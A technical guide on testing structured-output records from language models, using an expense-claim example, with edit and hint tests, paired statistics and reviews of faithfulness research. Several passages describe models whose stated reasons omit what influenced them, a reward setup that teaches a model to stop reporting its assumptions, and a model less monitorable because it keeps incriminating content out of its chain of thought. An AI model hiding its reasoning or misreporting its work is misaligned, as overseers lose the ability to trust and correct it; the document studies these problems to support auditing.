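|---|---|---|
| Deciding a claim under fixed rules | Justification | Checks against the receipts and the policy |
| Giving an employee reasons to appeal against | Justification | The same checks, with assumptions in their own field |
| Correcting a field and getting a new payment | Causal account | An edit test, or a program that recomputes the payment |
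| Finding out why the model accepts wine | Causal account | Edit and hint tests |
| Looking for favouritism or hidden aims | Causal account | Changed inputs, hint tests and evidence from outside the record |

### Editing a field

An edit test changes one entry and lets the model continue. *Project Ariadne* (2026), a framework for auditing language-model agents, replaces step *k* with a step that contradicts it, written as do(*s*ₖ = *s*′ₖ), and has the model regenerate the later steps and the answer. If the answer depends on the step, the answer should change.

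For the expense claim, the test marks the lunch ineligible.

1. Take the sound record and cut it off after `items`.
2. Change the entry for the lunch so that it reads:

```json
{"receipt": "R2", "quote": "Lunch 31.50", "amount": 31.50,
 "assumption": null, "rule": "no_rule_fits", "decision": "exclude"}
```

3. Give the model the original prompt, with the edited items as the start of its own response, and let it write the remaining fields.
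4. Compare the new payment with the one that the edited record implies. Only the dinner still counts, and 48.00 is below the cap, so a verdict that depends on the record must fall from 75.00 to 48.00.

Because the model also rewrites the total, the result can show where the dependence breaks down.

| New `eligible_total` | New `payment` | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 48.00 | 48.00 | The total follows the items, and the payment is consistent with both |
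| 48.00 | 75.00 | The total follows the items, but the payment doesn't follow the total |
| 79.50 | 75.00 | The model ignored the edit, perhaps by going back to the receipts |

The test needs an edit that should change the answer. Removing the wine from the wine record lowers the total from 101.50 to 79.50, but the payment stays at 75.00 because of the cap, so that edit can't be used to test the payment. Continuing the unedited record several times is also useful for measuring how often the payment changes by chance.

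A model that keeps the payment at 75.00 may be relying on the policy, which allows lunch. That result shows that the model can reach the payment without the record, but not that it did so the first time, when the record and the receipts agreed. A payment of 48.00 shows that the items can determine the payment, but not why the model chose those items.

Hidden reasoning complicates the test. If a reasoning model has already written "pay 75.00" there and that text stays in its context, the model can copy the payment from it regardless of what the record contains. The developer would also have to edit or remove the hidden text, which commercial services usually don't allow.

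### Planting a hint, removing steps and comparing texts

A hint test checks whether the record leaves out something that influenced the answer. The developer adds a remark to the input that should not affect the answer, then checks whether the record mentions it. For example, the developer could take the claim with the unclear "Set menu" receipt and add a note from the employee that says "My manager says these are always fine."

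1. Run a set of such claims several times without the note.
2. Run the same claims with the note.
3. Keep the claims where the decision changes from `cannot_decide` to `count` more often than it does by chance.
4. Count how many of those records mention the note.

Suppose the note changes the decision on 40 of 200 claims, and the note appears in 12 of those 40 records. The mention rate is 30%. The rate excludes the other 160 claims because a record need not mention a note that made no difference.

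The schema needs a field where the model can mention the hint, such as `assumption` in the expense schema. If every field were a number or a closed list, the mention rate would be zero for any model, and the test would measure the schema rather than the model. Khan and Bhuyan's experiment with the Batman articles is a related test for a citation field. In that experiment, a few copied words changed the citation but not the answer.

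Removing steps shows whether the model needs them. The developer asks for the payment without the `items` list and compares accuracy over many claims. If accuracy hardly changes, the model can do without the list, though it may still use the list when it is there. The expected effect of shuffling steps depends on the task. A sum doesn't depend on the order of the receipts, so a payment that changes when they are reordered suggests that the model relies on position. In a derivation where each step builds on the last, shuffling should make the answer worse. If it doesn't, the model may not be relying on the steps.

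If the hidden reasoning is available, the developer can compare it with the record. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) similarly compares thinking tokens with answers in open-weight reasoning models. If the hidden reasoning contained "over the cap anyway, so 75" and the record then gave three carefully reasoned items, that would be a clear warning that the record doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence that the record is faithful, because the model wrote the hidden reasoning too and may have omitted some influences on its answer. A commercial service may provide only a summary of the hidden reasoning, which adds another step between the computation and the text the developer sees.

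### Evidence from edited fields

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran the edit test on structured records. They chose four tasks in which a fixed procedure turns the record into the answer, so every edit has exactly one right consequence:

- **Grading chemistry answers:** the model marks each item on a checklist true or false, and the grade is the number of true items.
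- **Checking claims:** the model answers yes-or-no questions about a claim, which determine whether the evidence supports or refutes it.
- **Checking statements against a table:** the model writes a formal query, and the result of the query is the verdict.
- **Predicting what a program returns:** the model lists the value of each variable line by line, and the last values determine the output.

Researchers tested 12 open-weight models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters on 3,451 problems. After a model had written a record and an answer, they changed part of the record, planting an error if the record was right and correcting it if it was wrong. They then put the edited record back as the start of the model's response and had the model write only the answer.

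In one chemistry example, the model had marked seven of eight items true and given a grade of 7. Changing one of those seven items to false lowered the grade to 6, as it should. In a programming example, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 gives 8. If the intermediate value is changed from 4 to 7, the answer should be 14. A model that still answers 8 has worked from the code instead of the changed value.

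These are the averages over the 12 models:

| Task | Answer fits the model's own record | Answer fits the edited record | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Checking claims | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking tables | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Program output | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues focus on the drop from the first column to the last. In the text, they report it as around 18 to 23 points for every task except tables, although the averages over all 12 models are 18, 24 and 24. They conclude that the records influence the answers but don't reliably determine them.

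The drop overstates the problem, because it can never be negative and random mistakes alone can produce a drop. If a model's answer fit the record 80% of the time both before and after an edit, and its mistakes were independent, both answers would fit only 64% of the time. Comparing the first two columns gives a result that is easier to interpret. Editing the record reduced the fit slightly in chemistry grading and considerably more in checking claims and predicting program output. With tables, answers fit the edited record more often than the model's own record.

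The programming results are the best evidence that models answer without using their records. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an answer that fit its own record 74% of the time but fit an edited record only 17% of the time. For Qwen3-1.7B, both figures were 26%. The larger model should be better at working out an answer from a record, so its low score on edited records probably means it could read the code well enough to ignore them. Llama-3.1 70B fell only from 60% to 47%, so size alone doesn't explain the effect.

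Models also tended to follow a planted error more readily than a correction. This matters to a company whose reviewers correct a field and let the model finish the record. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because corrections apply only to problems where the model's record was wrong, and those problems may be harder.

Stronger instructions didn't solve the problem. The strongest prompt told the model to treat the record as the ultimate truth, even against common sense. With this prompt, the share of cases in which both of Qwen3-8B's answers fit rose from 52% to 63% in chemistry but fell from 31% to 21% in checking claims. Accuracy in checking claims also dropped, from 63% to 39%.

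Having a program do the last step worked much better. Eight of the models copied the record into a call to a program, which calculated the answer. In most cases this reduced the drop to under three points, though two small models still dropped 26 and 18 points in chemistry. The size of the improvement is less certain, because this part of the paper lists Qwen3-8B's original drop in checking claims as 63 points, while the main results list it as 41.

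Somov and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that models mostly struggled with the calculation, except in the programming task, where they think the models bypassed the record. The test can't separate these explanations, because a model that only has to copy the record doesn't need to calculate and has no answer of its own to substitute for the recorded one.

For the expense claim, a program should calculate `eligible_total` and `payment` from the items. This guarantees that the payment depends on the record, but nothing more. If a job title influenced the decision on the dinner, the program will still use that decision in its calculation.

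The experiments have limits as evidence for contract design. A prompt asked the models to write their records in a set format, but no schema was enforced during decoding, and a simple text search extracted the fields. Qwen's reasoning mode was off. The study excludes commercial models because, as Somov and colleagues explain, most don't give researchers enough control over the reasoning. The results therefore don't give a rate for a current commercial model under an enforced schema.

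### Evidence from prose

Most research on faithfulness concerns free-form reasoning, as Somov and colleagues point out. The hint tests below cover only prose, and it is unclear how well their results carry over to records with fixed fields.

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises the main findings. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues and Lanham and colleagues each found in experiments that a chain of thought is often a rationalisation after the fact. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models hints and found that the models rarely mentioned the ones that had influenced them.

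*Lie to Me* (2026) describes the earlier methods, in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, then looked at whether the answer changed. Paraphrasing tests whether the answer depends on the meaning of the reasoning or on its exact wording. Results varied with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so one test can't give a model a general faithfulness score.

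Another study covered there found that three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) were substantially more faithful than comparable models without a reasoning mode. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding, because a model can mention hints more often than earlier models and still do so rarely. The study used only multiple-choice exam questions and one kind of hint, which appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. Later work also found frequent unfaithful reasoning in natural settings without planted hints, so the problem isn't just a product of artificial tests.

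Fixed fields might help in a hint test, because an empty `assumption` field is easier to notice than a missing sentence in a long paragraph. They might also make things worse by giving the model a list of acceptable-sounding reasons to choose from. Running the same hint test on prose and structured versions of a task would help settle this.

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* describes an experiment by Park and colleagues with two probes, which are small classifiers trained on that activity. One probe predicts the right answer to a multiple-choice question and the other predicts the answer the model will give, so a disagreement suggests that the model has information it isn't using. Such methods don't rely on the model's own account, but Somov and colleagues note that the results are hard to match to meaningful steps such as "applied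 the rule on alcohol". An auditor would therefore have trouble linking the results to a field in the record.

### How training changes the stated reasons

Training that rewards only final answers can reinforce flawed reasoning. Rewarding records that pass the checks as well doesn't ensure that the model reasons as its records describe, because a model can also earn that reward by reaching its answer in some other way and learning to write a passing record. If this second method earns more reward, training will favour it.

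The `assumption` field shows how this could happen. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims need an assumption, and any record that states one goes to human review. The developer gives a reward of 1 for a correct payment made without review and 0 otherwise. Two models make the same assumptions and the same payments, and both are right on 90 of those 100 claims and on all the others. The model that states its assumptions gets an average reward of 0.90, while the one that leaves the field null gets 0.99. Training would therefore teach the model to stop reporting its assumptions but not to stop making them.

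Rewarding every stated assumption would teach the model to invent assumptions. Leaving the field out of the reward is safer, as is scoring it only on claims where the developer already knows whether an assumption is necessary. The same problem can arise without reinforcement learning. If a company trains a model only on old records that passed its checks, it leaves out the examples in which the model reported that it couldn't decide.

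Training can also make answers depend more on the record. Somov and colleagues trained two models on pairs of responses, in which the preferred response followed an edited record and the other kept the original answer. For Qwen3-8B, the share of cases in which both answers fit rose from 52% to 73% in chemistry and from 30% to 37% in predicting program output. In checking claims, the share fell from 31% to 29%, even though accuracy rose from 63% to 92%. For expense claims, a drawback of this training is that it rewards the model for following a record that contradicts the receipts.

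OpenAI has tried to avoid putting training pressure on its models' hidden reasoning. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, explains in the essay *An Alien Mind* that if training rewards the outcome of the reasoning and leaves the reasoning unsupervised, the model has no direct incentive to hide unwanted aims there, so the company can monitor the text for signs of trouble. He adds that this approach gives no guarantee for tendencies that don't depend on written reasoning.

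The rule is difficult to keep. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses a case in which language models that scored training runs could read the chains of thought of some recent OpenAI models. Redwood, an outside AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. OpenAI described the grading as accidental in the title of its analysis, so a developer who relies on unsupervised reasoning should check what the graders can read.

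A reasoning field in a contract doesn't get this protection, because it is part of the visible output, which users read, programs check and graders may score. Pachocki describes a similar difficulty with reasoning models in general, whose reasoning increasingly mixes with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. The company has to supervise many of these messages, so the line between supervised and unsupervised text is becoming less clear. It is best to treat a contract's reasoning field as something the model writes for a reader and to keep any hidden reasoning out of the reward.

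Even unsupervised reasoning may become less informative. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. Although Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall, OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

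OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) measures how well models reason without a written chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a written chain, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more capable models to be harder to monitor by reading their chains of thought.

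A model that can decide a claim without writing anything down depends less on the contract's fields, and a model with more control over its text can more easily make them look right. A developer who has run an edit or hint test should therefore run it again when the model changes, even if the new model passes more of the checks.

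## Testing a contract on one's own task

A company can't tell from published results whether a contract will make its processing of expense claims more reliable, because the effects vary with the model, the schema, the software and the scoring. Its finance department needs to test the contract on the company's own claims by comparing payments with and without it.

### Setting up the comparison

Suppose the department has 200 old claims, and two people have confirmed the right payment for each. The set should include difficult claims, such as those with unreadable receipts or totals just over the cap, because a contract may do no harm on easy ones. It should exclude any claims the developer used while writing the prompt. The model then processes every claim under four conditions:

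| Condition | Instructions | Schema enforced? | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | Work out the payment in prose | No | |
| Detailed prose | Cover every receipt, rule and sum in prose | No | Effect of asking for more analysis |
| Record requested | Put the same analysis in the fields | No | Effect of asking for the format |
| Record enforced | Same prompt as for "record requested" | Yes | Effect of the mask |

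The detailed prose condition comes from Fan, and the comparison of the last two conditions comes from Lee and colleagues. All four prompts need the same policy, definitions, examples and generous token limit.

Testing only one prompt wording per condition can mislead. When Nguyen and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B join the last letters of names, it averaged 85.9% when reasoning in prose (standard deviation 1.2 points across prompts and random seeds) and 77% when reasoning inside an enforced JSON record (standard deviation 27 points). One lucky prompt could have reversed that comparison, so several wordings of each condition are worth testing.

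The developer should also set the rule for retries before seeing any results. *LeakScale* (2026), a study of how exposure to test questions affects benchmark scores, regenerates a reply once if it hits the token limit, but never if it is complete but malformed. Whichever rule the developer chooses should apply in every condition, and the results should include how often first attempts were valid.

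### Recording the serving stack

The serving stack, meaning the software and hardware that turn a prompt into a record, can affect a model's accuracy. Ray ran the same answer-only schema on two engines, vLLM and SGLang. The results for two Qwen models held on both engines, but SmolLM2's accuracy changed with the engine. SGLang also needed a compatibility patch to a part of the model's computation unrelated to JSON. Ray therefore recommends recording the exact model version, tokenizer, engine, schema, hardware and patches.

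Customers of a commercial service can't see most of this. They can record the model's name, the date and the settings, and alternate between conditions instead of running one this week and another next week. Otherwise they could mistake a change on the provider's side, like the one Fan suspects caused a 30-point drop, for an effect of the contract.

Even tidying up the descriptive text in a program's code can change the prompt. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) tested schemas written with Pydantic, a Python library that copies the descriptive text of a class into the schema, and from there into the prompt. The study generates its printed prompts and schemas from a recorded version of the code, so they match what the models received.

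Storing every raw output with its stop reason also lets the developer correct a scoring mistake without calling the model again.

### Five measures

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Validity | Share of all outputs that parse and satisfy the schema |
| Answer accuracy | Share of all outputs with the right answer, in any format (lenient scoring) |
| Accuracy when executed | Share of all outputs that the receiving program accepts and that produce the right result (strict scoring) |
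| Wrong-valid rate | Share of all outputs that satisfy the schema but produce a wrong result |
| Agreement over repeated runs | Share of runs that give the most common answer to a problem, averaged over all problems |

Suppose the model produces 190 valid records for the 200 claims, and 171 of those records have the right payment. Of the ten invalid outputs, six contain the right payment somewhere. Validity is 95%, answer accuracy 88.5% and accuracy when executed 85.5%. The wrong-valid rate is 9.5%, which is validity minus accuracy when executed.

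The wrong-valid rate matters because a wrong-valid record leads to a payment of the wrong amount, perhaps without anyone noticing, whereas a person can deal with an invalid record in a few minutes.

Larger models also produce records that are valid but wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that even models with more than 97% valid output got 17% to 31% of individual values wrong. A record is right only if every value that matters is right. If a record has ten such values, each with an 83% chance of being right, and errors are independent, about 16% of records would have all ten right.

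### How answer extraction creates or hides an effect

Under lenient scoring, a program or a judge model has to find the answer in the output before marking it. If it finds answers more easily in one format than in another, the scores can differ even when the reasoning is equally good. Lee and colleagues compared their automatic scorer with a judge model on competition mathematics. The scorer rejected "10%" where the reference answer was 10, and "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where it was "3,5,7". It rejected answers that the judge accepted in 3.3% of free-form outputs, 4.4% of JSON outputs and 10.5% of Markdown outputs. Using the scorer alone would have made Markdown look about seven points worse than free-form output.

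Answer extraction can also favour the contract. Suppose a program takes the last number in a prose answer, and the model writes, "Pay 75.00, because the cap applies to the total of 79.50." The program takes 79.50 and marks a right answer wrong, but it would read a `payment` field correctly. A lenient judge can also hide errors. If the reasoning field gives 75.00 but `payment` contains 57.00, a judge that reads the whole record may accept it, although the company would pay 57.00.

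Asking for a fixed last line in the prose conditions avoids most of these problems. Reading 50 rejected outputs from each condition should reveal many of the rest.

Scoring can be too strict about format. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a collection of tests for AI agents, describes checkers that reject recognisable content because a number is written as 4.0 instead of 4 or a field name is spelled in another style. The scorer should apply the same standard as the receiving program. If the payment system accepts both 75 and 75.00, the scorer should too.

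Benchmarks also differ in how they handle invalid outputs. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) retries them and scores only the outputs that parse, which left 626 trials for GPT 5.1 but 554 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *MathlibPR* (2026), a benchmark for reviewing changes to a library of formal proofs, counts invalid outputs as errors. In the example with 200 claims, the first method gives an accuracy of 90% and the second 85.5%. The first method especially inflates accuracy if the model fails to produce valid records for the hardest claims.

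### The Constraint Tax

Ray's *The Constraint Tax* (May 2026) measures validity and correctness separately for models small enough to run on a phone or a cheap graphics processor. The main run tested three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, each on 1,000 synthetic problems in five modes. The paper mainly compares requesting JSON in the prompt with enforcing a schema that contains only the answer.

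| Measure | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Answer accuracy | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Accuracy when executed | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong-valid rate | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Enforcement lowered answer accuracy by 8.7 points. Accuracy when executed fell by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. Without enforcement, many right answers were in outputs that a program couldn't use. The larger change was in how the models failed. When the prompt only requested JSON, 38.5% of outputs were visibly broken, and a program could have passed them to a person. With enforcement, almost none were visibly broken, but nearly nine in ten outputs were wrong with no outward sign.

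The wrong-valid rate rose by 39 points, mainly because there were more valid records. The share of valid records with a wrong answer also rose, from 80% to 89%.

The average also combines very different results. On tracking objects through a series of swaps, enforcement lowered both answer accuracy and accuracy when executed from 29.0% to 16.5%. On arithmetic, answer accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3%, but accuracy when executed rose from 3.3% to 5.3%. On true-or-false logic, accuracy when executed rose from 27.2% to 33.3%. Scores on the other two tasks, joining letters and choosing the arguments of a tool call, were at or near zero with and without enforcement, so they couldn't show a loss.

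Part of the loss in accuracy may come from using an answer-only schema. Ray tested this on four small models with only 20 problems per task. Answer accuracy was 31.5% when the models were asked for JSON, 26.8% with an answer-only schema and 36.5% with a schema that also had a rationale field. It was highest, at 40.7%, when the models reasoned first and formatted the answer afterwards.

**The model that gained.** Ray defines the constraint tax as

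max(0, baseline accuracy − accuracy with the constraint)

so any gain counts as zero. SmolLM2-1.7B has a tax of zero, but the other published figures make it possible to work out roughly how much it gained:

| Model | JSON requested, answer accuracy | JSON requested, executed | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.6% | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.7% | 24.3% | 11.7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | about 13% | about 3% | 18.7% |

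SmolLM2 gained about 16 points when enforcement was run. Without enforcement, only about 47% of its outputs were valid, and most of its right answers were among the invalid ones. If its gain is counted as zero, the average loss across the three executed comparisons is 6.2 points. If the gain is included, the average loss is 1.0. Developers testing a contract on their own task should therefore count gains as well as losses.

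In a separate test, Qwen2.5-3B's answer accuracy fell from 39.0% to 23.7%. Ray tested no model above 3 billion parameters and doesn't claim the loss continues in larger models. Other studies found little or no loss when several larger models used short schemas.

### The calendar task

Ray's calendar task is a cleaner test because every output was valid in both modes. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar records. Its execution accuracy was 91.5% when the prompt requested JSON and 48.0% when the engine enforced the schema.

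| Result | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 183 | 96 |
| Only the duration wrong | 8 | 102 |
| Only the topic wrong | 7 | 0 |
| Several fields wrong | 2 | 2 |

A third mode, "delayed packaging", also scored 91.5%, but this isn't independent evidence, because a program produced its records by rewriting those from the first mode, so the score had to be the same.

The paper doesn't establish why 102 of the 104 errors had only the duration wrong. Something about the duration field seems a more likely cause than a general decline in reasoning, because the model only had to copy a number from the request, and it copied the other details almost perfectly.

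One possible explanation is that the prompts differed. The published prompt includes an instruction to return JSON and the name of the tool, but none of the field names. Yet all 200 records from the first mode satisfied a schema that requires exact names such as `duration_minutes` and forbids any others. A small model is unlikely to produce those names every time without being given them. Perhaps the real prompt contained more than the published one, or a program renamed the fields before validation. If only one mode received the field names, the comparison isn't a fair test of the mask.

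The order of the fields could also matter. The duration comes first in the request but right after the start time in the schema. Without enforcement, the model could have output the fields in another order.

The third candidate is the engine, which has to turn the duration's minimum of 1 into rules about which digits may follow one another. The duration is the only number in the schema, so a mistake in those rules would affect only this field.

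A few short runs could distinguish between these explanations: one with identical prompts, one without the minimum, one with the duration in another position and one on a second engine. Ray used a second engine for the answer-only schema but not for the calendar task. The calendar result comes from one small model on one engine. It shows that perfect validity can hide a severe fault, but not how common such faults are.

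Counting errors by field helps developers see where to look for the cause, because an overall accuracy of 48% doesn't reveal that 102 durations were wrong.

### A paired test, worked through

Running the same claims with and without the contract makes it possible to compare the results claim by claim. Suppose the 200 claims come out like this:

| | Right with the contract | Wrong with the contract |
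|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | 120 | 30 |
| **Wrong without it** | 14 | 36 |

Accuracy is 75% without the contract (150 claims) and 67% with it (134), a loss of 8 points. McNemar's test determines whether chance could explain this. It ignores the 156 claims on which both conditions were right or both were wrong, because they don't favour either side. If the contract made no difference, the other 44 would split about evenly. With *b* claims right only without the contract and *c* right only with it, the statistic is

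(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 14)² / (30 + 14) = 256 / 44 ≈ 5.8

If the contract had no effect, a value at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.02). The loss is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 14.4 points. Treating the two sets of results as separate samples would give *p* ≈ 0.08, because that test doesn't account for both sets covering the same claims.

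A smaller sample could miss this loss. With 100 claims and the same proportions, the split would be 15 to 7, the test statistic 2.9 and *p* about 0.09. If the true loss is 8 points and the conditions disagree on 22% of claims, a test at the 5% level detects the loss about 40% of the time with 100 claims and about two thirds of the time with 200. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly 270 claims. For a loss of 3 points, that number rises to about 1,900. A small company may not have that many claims, and should then report the confidence interval instead of concluding that the contract is harmless.

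Fan's tests of Claude Opus 4.7 show how the choice of which results to combine can change the conclusion. The split of 10 to 3 in favour of free text on competition mathematics could be due to chance, and so could the split of 17 to 9 on graduate-level science. Combined, they give 27 to 12, with *p* = 0.024. Fan rightly labels this combination exploratory, since adding a third set of very hard problems, which split 41 to 40, raises *p* to 0.17. Developers should decide which problem sets to combine before they see the results.

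### Agreement over repeated runs

A model can give different answers to the same claim on different days, which makes an audit harder and adds noise to the paired test. To measure this variation, the developer runs each claim perhaps ten times with the same settings. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), a study of data analysis by language models, measures the share of runs that match the most common output. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) compares the most common output with the second most common and scores a tie as zero. If five runs give a payment of 75.00 and five give 79.50, the first method gives a score of 50% and the second gives zero.

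Even at temperature zero, where the program always picks the most likely token, answers can differ between runs. In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025), four models marked faulty lines of code 13 times per case at this setting. The marked lines differed between runs in 42% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

Structured records also vary between runs. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) used a model to extract legal issues and citations from court judgments, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed. Agreement between two runs was 78.3% for issues and 73.2% for citations, on a scale where 100% means complete agreement. The model's agreement with a human expert was about the same.

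Overall scores can hide changes in individual decisions. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 sorted the same 1,131 records for a literature review twice. The overall scores were nearly the same, but the decision changed for 94 records. If someone had altered the schema between the runs, they could have mistaken those changes for an effect of the new schema. Running the free-form condition twice shows how much disagreement to expect when nothing has been altered.

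Evidence on whether a contract makes answers more consistent is limited. *Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata Using an Ontology-Constrained LLM Agent* (2026) restricted some fields to terms from standard vocabularies. The share of these fields with the same answer in all three runs rose from 78.7% to 95.4%, while the share for the other fields fell slightly, from 94.9% to 92.2%. The restricted vocabulary therefore seems to have improved consistency.

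Agreement is most useful when measured field by field. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) ran the same 44 questions about a paper eight times. The average similarity of the answers was 0.750 for descriptive questions and 0.586 for interpretive ones. In the expense record, `amount` should hardly vary, while `assumption` probably will.

Some variation is harmless. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that variation in which tools agents used predicted failure, but variation in the values they passed to those tools didn't, since most of it was like writing "alice" for "Alice". In an expense claim, however, one of the values is the amount to be paid, so the developer has to decide which differences matter.

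A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong, or give a different answer in another format. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked models questions with many acceptable answers. Asked to name a fruit, GPT-5.6 Terra answered "mango" in 20 of 20 ordinary replies and "apple" in 20 of 20 JSON replies.

JSON also made different models' answers more alike. When Parikh asked for any word, "serendipity" rose from 41% of answers to 64% with JSON. Across all the questions, though, each model's own answers varied almost as much between runs as without JSON. Enforcing the schema added almost nothing to the effect of requesting JSON. The study doesn't measure accuracy, because these questions had no wrong answers. It suggests caution when several models agree on a JSON answer, because the format may have contributed to the agreement.

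### When revision attends to form

Under many contracts, the model revises its work after a failed check. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) describes how this can go wrong. Qwen3-8B answered questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. After each wrong answer, it diagnosed the mistake and tried again. In one version it wrote the diagnosis in prose, while in the other, constrained decoding made it choose one of five error types and write a rule for correcting the error.

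Accuracy on 100 questions was 50% with prose diagnoses and 38% with structured ones. In 96 of the 100 first structured diagnoses, the model identified the format of its answer as the problem, rather than its search for facts or its reasoning. On 58 questions, it made the same formatting error in every attempt. Zhou calls this "structure snowballing" and suggests that following the schema leaves a small model too little capacity to find deeper mistakes.

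The experiment doesn't establish that explanation. The scoring required an exact match, so it rejected "Three" when the reference was "three centuries", and a formatting error was the right diagnosis. The structured version included an instruction to write "Three centuries" and succeeded, while the prose version noted the difference in wording but repeated "Three". Many of the 96 diagnoses may have been right for the same reason.

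Another problem is that the choice of questions largely determined the baseline. Zhou included 55 questions because the prose version had solved them on a later attempt and 45 because it had failed on them, which implies a baseline of 55%, not the reported 50%. A fresh run of the prose version would have shown how much of the drop was due to the selection.

The drop itself is also uncertain. The model answered 23 questions correctly only with prose diagnoses and 11 only with structured ones. McNemar's statistic is 4.2 (*p* ≈ 0.04) by the formula above, but Zhou used a common small-sample correction, which gives 3.56 (*p* = 0.059).

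Structure snowballing is still a plausible risk for a contract. If a program rejects the wine record for a misspelt quotation, the model may correct the spelling but leave the wine in the total. Comparing answers before and after revision would reveal this. Zhou proposes lifting the constraint temporarily when the model repeats a correction without success.

### Finding the fault

The table starts from what a developer is likely to notice. It is best to change one thing at a time and rerun the same claims after each change.

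| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs don't parse | The model adds prose or breaks the quoting | Read the raw outputs | Enforce the schema |
| Records stop halfway | They hit the token limit | Count the stop reasons | Raise the limit or shorten the record |
| Validity rises but answer accuracy falls | The record leaves no room for reasoning | Let the model reason before the record | Keep the reasoning step |
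| One format scores much worse than the others | The scorer misses its answers | Read 50 rejected outputs per format | Correct the scorer and rescore all conditions |
| Most errors are in one field | Its position, limits or engine support are at fault | Change these one at a time | Redesign the field or switch engines |
| Valid records contain invented values | The schema has no way to abstain | Delete a fact from the input | Allow null or "cannot decide" |
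| The draft is right but the record is wrong | The second call changes the answer | Compare the two answers | Repeat the second call, then ask a person |
| Answers change between identical runs | The input or a field definition is ambiguous | Measure agreement field by field | Clarify the definition or send the claim to a person |
| Accuracy changes although nobody edited anything | The provider changed its service | Rerun a fixed set of old claims | Fix the model version where possible |
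| Revision improves validity but not accuracy | The feedback only concerns the format | Score answers before and after revision | Include errors of content in the feedback |
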